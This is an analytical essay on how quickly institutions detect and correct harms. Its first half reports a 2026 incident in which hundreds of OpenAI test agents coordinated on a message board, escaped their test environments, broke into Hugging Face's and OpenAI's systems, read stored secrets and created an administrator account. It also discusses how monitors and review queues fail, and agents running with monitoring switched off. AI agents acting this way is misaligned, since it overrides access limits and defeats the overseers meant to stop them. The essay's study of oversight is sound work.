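| 19 July, 12:03 | Were breaking into OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI received an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told the public |
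| 16 November | | California sued OpenAI |

The agents' cooperation spread quickly. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had found it and sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, nearly ten a minute. About 700 of them joined the attack. Redwood Research, whose chief scientist worked on the investigation, writes in its web version of the report that 533 agents were active on the board as the attack took off, and over 90% of them quickly took part.

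The attack apparently slowed before anyone intervened. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, including those of the main coordinators, and METR does not know why.

Some of the times are uncertain or missing. METR had only approximate start and end times for each agent, so it estimated when individual actions happened and checked its method against 20 exact times. METR did not examine how OpenAI responded, so the response times come from OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, dates the detection only to "earlier this week". If that means Monday 13 July, the day Hugging Face cut off the agents, detection took about two days and the response less than one.

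### Noticed but not understood

KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the attack by itself, days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were involved. The alert that started OpenAI's response came more than eight days after the agents first obtained Hugging Face's internal data.

But people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June the on-call staff traced suspicious activity to a security test and let the test continue. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded the service, staff found an unauthorised account and took the service offline the same day. They resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

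OpenAI therefore had two weeks between the June alert and the attack on Hugging Face. That was enough time to stop the tests, but the staff didn't understand how serious the problem was. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not recognize the importance of the agents' messages. Similarly, Knight Capital's staff did not read the emails that could have warned them.

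Stopping one test on 27 June might not have been enough, since the agents got around the July repairs quickly. OpenAI would probably have had to suspend all tests of this kind until it understood the behaviour. The delay since May may also have made the problem worse, because the model behind most of the attack had been in training while agents were using the earlier message board. OpenAI's later review of one training run found that serious forms of unauthorised communication became much more common as training went on.

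The agents' speed mattered more after the alert arrived on 19 July. Staff took five hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the tests. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and credentials, and one created a new administrator account. Three minutes before the shutdown began, an agent completed the exercise OpenAI had set it.

The companies could repair most of the damage by replacing stolen credentials and rebuilding the affected machines. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, but found no tampering with its public models.

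Other incidents may have gone unnoticed for longer. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI 118 days after the company's public disclosure. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 times it had lost control of agents during testing, but told the public about only 27 (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). An OpenAI spokesman replied that the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory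 had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The warnings in May and June partly support Bonta's claim. They gave OpenAI reason to expect that agents would escape their test environments again, but not necessarily that hundreds would attack another company together.

### Time to review and patch

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose that AI companies report how long they take to deal with such problems. The researchers work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Their measure, time to review and patch, adds up three intervals:

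time to review and patch = time until a monitor flags the activity + time until a person begins to review the flag + time from then until the company fixes the problem

An AI agent's monitor is usually another AI model that reads records of what the agent does. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company ended the run 2.5 hours after that. The whole response took about two hours and 48 minutes, nearly 90% of it after the person had started the review.

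In the terms used for the billing office, the waits for a flag and for a reviewer are part of detection time. The last interval is roughly response time, though it also includes the time the reviewer needs to recognise the harm. The whole measure is therefore close to correction time, but it leaves out problems that no monitor flags, however long the harm continues.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest covering those cases by planting deliberate faults in the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. American airport security similarly projects fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray images. Apollo has tested AI companies' monitors this way, but nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review the flags.

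A burst of alerts lengthens the wait for a reviewer. Suppose a team can review 60 alerts an hour and normally receives 40. During an incident, the monitors raise 120 an hour for five hours, so 300 are left waiting. An alert raised at the end of the burst waits five hours for a reviewer. Even if the incident ends then, the team can work through the backlog at only 20 alerts an hour, so clearing it takes 15 hours. If the agents keep working in the meantime, they can set off more alerts and lengthen the queue. Pistillo and colleagues want governments to treat a sudden increase in this wait as a sign that they may need to intervene.

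Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and software reduces these to the roughly 50 that staff review. In the researchers' example, an incident produces 5,000 more flags, which would take staff 100 weeks to review at that rate. But those flags would add only 5% to what the software handles in a week, so the backlog would be that long only if most of them got through the filter. The researchers also accept that reviewers could work faster in an emergency.

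The same figures imply that staff see only one record in every one or two million, so they rely heavily on the filter.

### Faster development and hidden evidence

People also have less time to learn how each new model behaves. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on tasks with a clear test of success about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic's own figures, reported by Pistillo and colleagues, also show AI doing more of this work. The share of the company's research and development led by Claude, with people supervising and approving the results, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

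Outsiders cannot fully check METR's estimate because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic argued that publishing it could help other developers speed up. This reason is plausible, since faster rivals would leave everyone less time to correct harms, but the people who most need to judge the pace have to rely on a summary. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the assessment also omitted a planned check of how much computing power the company devotes to safety.

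If the estimate is right, models now make as much progress on such tasks during a three-month outside review as they used to make in six months. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* raises the concern that human and institutional processes may not speed up alongside the research. Faster progress does not necessarily mean more harm, and better models may also be better at checking other models. But a company that discovers a dangerous behaviour three months late will have built more on the affected model than it would have before.

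### Who could have stopped the tests

Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, which is whether anyone can stop a system, from institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it.

OpenAI had technical control, since it took the compromised service offline in a day and later shut down the tests. On 27 June its staff also had time. Its leaders lacked information because nobody had explained to them what the messages meant. It is less clear how much authority the on-call staff had. OpenAI has since promised to specify who can decide to pause or end an activity, which suggests that the earlier rules were vague.

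Rosenbacke and colleagues want to make institutional control possible by giving every consequential decision a named person responsible for it and an outside supervisor with the power to stop it. Their example is Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to halt the production line and may not be punished for it. At most AI companies, they argue, outsiders can ask questions, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. METR's role in the July incident fits this description. METR agreed the terms of its investigation ten days after OpenAI began stopping the tests, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report.

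Rosenbacke and colleagues also see competition as an obstacle, because a company that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals. But OpenAI has stopped or slowed its own work several times. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the model behind most of the attack. In August it said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

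In the clearest case, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it showed more deception and did not reliably stay within the tasks it was authorised to do. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the decision may have delayed OpenAI by only weeks.

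The shelved release shows that someone at OpenAI had the authority and time to say no, despite the competition. But a release is one of the easiest decisions to stop, because the company chooses the date, tests the model first and can wait without letting any harm continue, much as the FDA could while thalidomide was still off the American market. Agents that are already running, however, keep acting while people decide what to do.

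A check before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face either. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, and the attack happened during the kind of testing that is supposed to make releases safe.

### Whether monitors can keep up

AI monitors could in principle let oversight keep pace with AI agents, because they can read the agents' work about as fast as the agents produce it. Hugging Face detected the attack with the help of AI that sorts real signs of trouble from ordinary activity. It then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. Safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company switched to a model it could run on its own computers.

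OpenAI is similarly confident about its new monitors, which examine the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. It says they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That seems plausible, but it is the company's own judgement in hindsight. An alert would have helped only if the team had acted on it. In June, the on-call staff had received an alert and let the test continue.

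Pistillo and colleagues doubt that monitors are enough. A monitor may have the same blind spots as the agents it watches, and agents at OpenAI have started work with monitoring switched off. When a monitor does work, people still have to interpret its warnings.

METR ran into this problem itself. The records were too long for its three investigators to read, so they used AI agents to search them. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, including mistakes that the investigators took some time to catch. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it. The investigators then had to work out how far to trust the analysis.

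Better monitors can therefore greatly shorten detection time without shortening response time much. OpenAI took 2.5 hours to end a run after a person started reviewing it, and that step would have taken just as long if the monitor had flagged the run instantly.

To address this, OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. On 19 July, a pause after 30 minutes would have come more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds, much like a trading halt.

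Pausing a test on a false alarm does little harm, since the company can run it again. Pausing agents that do much of a company's everyday work is more disruptive, and Claude already writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its software. Pistillo and colleagues warn that long review times may push companies to let AI agents handle the alerts. That could cut response times to seconds for harms the agents are set up to stop, but people might then learn of an unfamiliar harm only after it had spread.

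## Whether AI will shorten institutional decisions or run into bottlenecks

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI took steps in seconds that staff needed hours to respond to. Few institutions face this yet, because people still carry out most stages of their decisions. AI might cut the time those decisions take from years to days, or it might speed up little more than the paperwork.

### The case for great compression

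MacAskill and Moorhouse expect something like the century of change in ten years that they imagined, because AI research effort is growing so fast. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they estimate that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that better software lets the same hardware run about ten times as many equally capable models as it could a year earlier. Together, these increase AI research effort about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. Once AI does as much research as people do, total effort would grow at close to AI's rate. The estimate assumes that trends measured up to early 2025 continue, and it doesn't measure what the added research effort would achieve.

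*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) describes millions of copies of a future AI working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought this could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. In a November 2026 video for investors, he said four major diseases could stop being great unsolved problems in less than ten years, according to *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (EconoTimes, 2026).

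Amodei does not ignore clinical trials. He argues that many of them are slow because the drugs barely work, and statistics support him. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the size of the drug's effect. A drug that works twice as well needs a quarter of the patients, and finding patients often takes a large part of a trial's time. But a side effect that appears after two years still takes two years to appear.

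Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review article that calls Amodei's forecast impossible because new drugs typically spend seven years in human testing. Seven years of testing would fit within the forecast's ten, but would leave only about three years to find the drugs, and roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. Chris Boshoff, Pfizer's chief scientific officer, describes more gradual gains. Pfizer wants to double the number of promising drugs it can successfully test in late-stage trials, which would waste fewer years on failures without shortening any single trial.

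### Why adoption may take decades

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by Knight Columbia in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the case that change will be slow. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into a product, and reorganising work around that product, which takes years. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little by installing electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

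The risk of mistakes also limits how quickly AI can be put to use. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could put more of them on the road only as fast as was safe.

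In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI tends to speed up steps that aren't causing the delay. Earlier software has already sped up the easy parts of most office work, and regulation or another outside constraint slows the rest. In competitive fields, one side's gain can also cancel the other's. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (2026), Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan apply this to lawsuits, where a lawyer who saves a day on one filing may have to answer several more from an opponent with the same tools.

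The group behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, replied in AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, denying that advanced AI will spread slowly or that strict speed limits apply to its progress. The two sides also disagree about how fast people are adopting AI now. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the *International AI Safety Report*, found that AI had spread faster than the personal computer, with at least 700 million people using leading systems every week. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to count hours of use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Both measures can be accurate, but hours are probably the better guide to whether an institution has changed how it decides.

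The best evidence for fast adoption comes from AI companies. At Anthropic, for example, the share of research led by Claude rose steeply during 2026. But Anthropic makes the tool, and its programmers needed no new building or licence to use it. Outside the industry, AI was still marginal in most people's daily lives in September, according to *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (Lambert, 2026).

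The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computing to speed up much more than drug development, where experiments are slow. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, accepts that self-improving AI could cause a break with the past, after which his framework would no longer apply. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and criticise people who treat today's institutions as fixed. For example, they want anyone who points out that clinical trials take years to also ask whether trials could be quicker.

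A middle view is that the speed-up will differ by field. Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, expects regulation and trials to hold medicine back more than ever as laboratory work gets faster.

### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

Suppose a process takes 100 days, 30 of them spent on paperwork, and AI makes the paperwork ten times as fast. The paperwork now takes three days and the rest still takes 70, so the process takes 73. Even if the paperwork were instant, the process would still take 70 days.

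In general, if a fraction $f$ of the time goes on a step that becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, gives the example of a step that takes 20% of the time and becomes 20 times as fast. The whole job becomes only 1.235 times as fast, and the limit is 1.25 times, however fast that step gets.

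AI also increases the share of time taken by the slow steps, from 70% to 96% in the 100-day process. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes the same effect in a model of AI research, where the tasks that only people can do eventually limit the pace. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) attributes the limit to whatever is new in a task, which still needs human effort.

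The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another. If staff already did the 30 days of paperwork during a 70-day laboratory test, speeding up the paperwork would save no time. An institution can also save more time than the formula gives by rearranging the steps, as Covid vaccine makers did when they ran several stages at once.

The formula also assumes that the faster step is done as well as before. If mistakes in hurried paperwork force two in five applications to repeat the 70-day stage, the average total rises by 28 days to 101 days, one day longer than before AI.

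### Rules, permits and drug reviews

American agencies began using AI on this kind of work in earnest in 2025. Most of the published times cover a single step, and one is only a target.

| Work | Usual time | Faster time | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a significant federal rule | About four years on average, in 16 cases | 30 days from idea to first full draft (a target) | AI drafting |
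| Some tasks in a drug review | Three days | Minutes, according to one reviewer | AI assistant |
| Environmental assessment of a project | Up to a year | About 14 days, and 11 for one mine | Emergency procedures |

The four-year average comes from a 2009 study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The target comes from the Department of Transportation, whose rules include those for aircraft and pipelines. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the department planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini, and that its general counsel had told staff they needed only "good enough" rules. In a demonstration, Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule but seemed to lack the regulation's text.

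After an agency drafts a significant rule, the White House may take 90 days to review it before the agency proposes it and another 90 before it becomes final. The public normally gets about 60 days to comment, and a major rule takes effect at least 60 days after publication. These periods add up to 300 days. If AI made everything else instant, a rule that now takes four years would still take up to ten months, but that would be almost five times as fast. The legal periods are therefore a smaller obstacle than the analysis, negotiation and waiting for someone's attention that take up most of the four years, and AI can help with only some of those.

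Courts can undo the time an agency saves by using AI. New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity followed 246 legal disputes over the first Trump administration's regulatory decisions and found that agencies lost or backed down in 192 of them, often after skipping a required step or giving poor reasons. Those defeats did not involve language models, but an agency that accepts barely adequate drafts from one is likely to lose in the same way and have to start again.

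Agencies have also used AI to choose which rules to abolish. The *Washington Post* reported in July 2025 that a tool built by the Department of Government Efficiency had helped decide on 1,083 sections of housing regulation in under two weeks. One employee said the tool had made several errors.

Errors that anyone can look up do not last long, but a plausible misreading of a housing law would be much harder to find. In May 2025 a White House commission on children's health published a report that cited nonexistent studies, and some of its references contained traces of ChatGPT. Journalists at the news site NOTUS found the false citations within a week.

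The FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025, the same month it announced drug reviews that would take one to two months. The claim that AI cut tasks from three days to minutes comes from a reviewer quoted in the agency's own announcement. Other employees told CNN that Elsa sometimes made up studies, so they had to check its output. Checking uses up part of the time saved, and a reviewer with a one-month deadline has a reason to skip it.

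The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is building AI tools for permitting that search past environmental reviews and sort public comments. But governments can also speed up decisions without AI, by removing the steps at which outsiders catch mistakes. AI contributed little to the shorter environmental assessments in the table. In April 2025 the Interior Department adopted emergency procedures that shortened assessments from as much as a year to about two weeks and did not require the department to seek public comment. It approved a uranium mine in Utah after 11 days. A two-week review can use only what people already know, because a survey of nesting birds, for example, has to wait for the nesting season.

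Where those steps remain, AI may overwhelm them with submissions. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. The people behind them did this without modern AI, which could make every comment different and the fakes harder to filter out.

### Four tests in late 2026

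On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Someone reading one line a second without a break would need 197 days to finish it. Lean's community certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks.

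A computer could check the proof this quickly because mathematicians had already spent years building the checker. People still had to confirm that the formal statement matched the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is short. No such checker exists for a drug's side effects or the fairness of a benefits rule. Understanding the proof also takes longer than certifying it, though a 76,000-line version appeared within five days.

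Ten days after the proof, Anthropic published new results on lattice cryptography, a family of codes designed to withstand quantum computers. NIST, the American standards agency, announced on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. A panel of cryptographers found that the new attack does not break those standards, though the panel expects the attack to improve.

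NIST decided within three days, which is quick for a government agency, but its decision was to change nothing. It had taken about eight years, from 2016 to 2024, to choose and publish its first standards of this type, and it did not plan to finish phasing out the older codes until 2035. If the attack had broken the new standards, experts might have recognised the problem just as quickly, but replacing the standards in computers around the world would have taken years. AI could test replacement codes faster, but millions of organisations would still have to install them.

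Papers are arriving faster at arXiv, a website where scientists post them before journals review them, but checking has not sped up. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators saw more papers with little substance. From 1 October, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, which it called a stopgap. October's total still rose to 42,152, a record at the time.

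One month of data can't show that the cap failed, since submissions might have risen further without it. But a limit per person doesn't limit how many people submit. At two papers each, October's total required at least 21,076 submitters. The cap also applies equally to careful and careless authors, because telling them apart is the task that overwhelmed the moderators.

In mid-November, a series of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and others. The companies and the government said they had no evidence that the outages were connected. But the Associated Press reported that organisations were racing to repair software flaws that AI had found, and that the director of national intelligence blamed such repairs for the NSA outage.

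A hasty correction can also do harm. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand. Testing the update on a few computers first would have prevented most of the damage. But such testing also leaves the remaining computers unprotected for longer, which is risky because attackers can use AI to find the same flaws.

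### Laws that take years

Lawmakers face a harder version of this choice, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their risks appears slowly. Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for proof. Descriptions of the technology also go out of date. In February 2026, the researchers reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By December, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Often" is a lower standard than "reliably", but the change is still large for ten months.

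The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious law on the subject.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| August 2024 | The law enters into force |
| February 2025 | Bans on a few uses of AI begin to apply |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The Commission can start to fine those developers |
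| December 2027 | Rules begin for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit, originally due in August 2026 |
| August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices, originally due in August 2027 |

The last two dates come from an agreement that EU negotiators reached in May 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The rules on hiring will begin to apply six years and eight months after the proposal, a period in which a model that changed every month would change 80 times.

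The original proposal had no specific rules for models like the one behind ChatGPT, and lawmakers added them during the negotiations. The slowness helped here, because a law passed in 2022 would have needed amending almost immediately. The postponement is harder to defend on those grounds. Someone rejected by a faulty hiring program in 2027 gets less protection because committees did not finish their standards.

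AI could help draft those standards, but companies, governments and consumer groups would still have to agree on them. Lawmakers can also save time by allowing parts of a law to be updated without passing a new one. The AI Act lets the Commission update the computing threshold above which the strictest duties for general-purpose models apply. Governments similarly used the Montreal Protocol's regular reviews to tighten its limits on CFCs.

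### Whether action or correction gains more

Drafting, searching and sorting documents will probably speed up first, since AI already does them well and they need nothing from the physical world. Checking will follow where a computer can verify the answer, as in mathematics and some software. Patient trials, wildlife surveys, consultations and court hearings will change more slowly. Agreement between people who want different things may hardly speed up. Even Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls it deeply unclear whether our social and political systems are mature enough for the power AI will bring.

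A harmful action often needs only the early steps on that list, but correcting it usually needs the later ones too. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker can skip the slow process of changing an organisation. Defence relies on many bodies working together, and in the United States decades of added procedure have given many of them a chance to block action. Their argument for slow adoption is about jobs and productivity, and they do not claim that slow adoption protects anyone from misuse.

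Suppose AI makes the billing office ten times as fast at billing, so that it sends out 1,000 wrong bills a day instead of 100, and also helps with the correction. Customers still can't see the error for the first 30 days, but AI cuts the other 210 days of detection to 21. Paperwork makes up 30% of the 60-day response, and AI makes it ten times as fast, which shortens the response to about 44 days.

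| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong bills a day | 100 | 1,000 |
| Detection time | 240 days | 51 days |
| Response time | 60 days | 44 days |
| Total wrong bills | 30,000 | about 95,000 |

The harm still triples even though correction becomes three times as fast. The result would be different if AI read every bill before it went out, because the office would no longer depend on its customers to find the error. It would also be different if the harmful action had its own bottlenecks. For example, AI can't quickly pour the concrete for a badly planned dam, so faster analysis might help the dam's critics more than its builders.

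Defenders can sometimes use the faster tools too. Programs that find software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and Kapoor and Narayanan note that these programs became a standard part of defence because defenders had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems. They expect the change to be rough for hospitals, schools and power grids, which have fewer experts to fix flaws. They estimate that restricting the release of a powerful model would give these institutions a few months at most before similar models became widely available. They would rather governments spent money now on helping these institutions find and fix their flaws.
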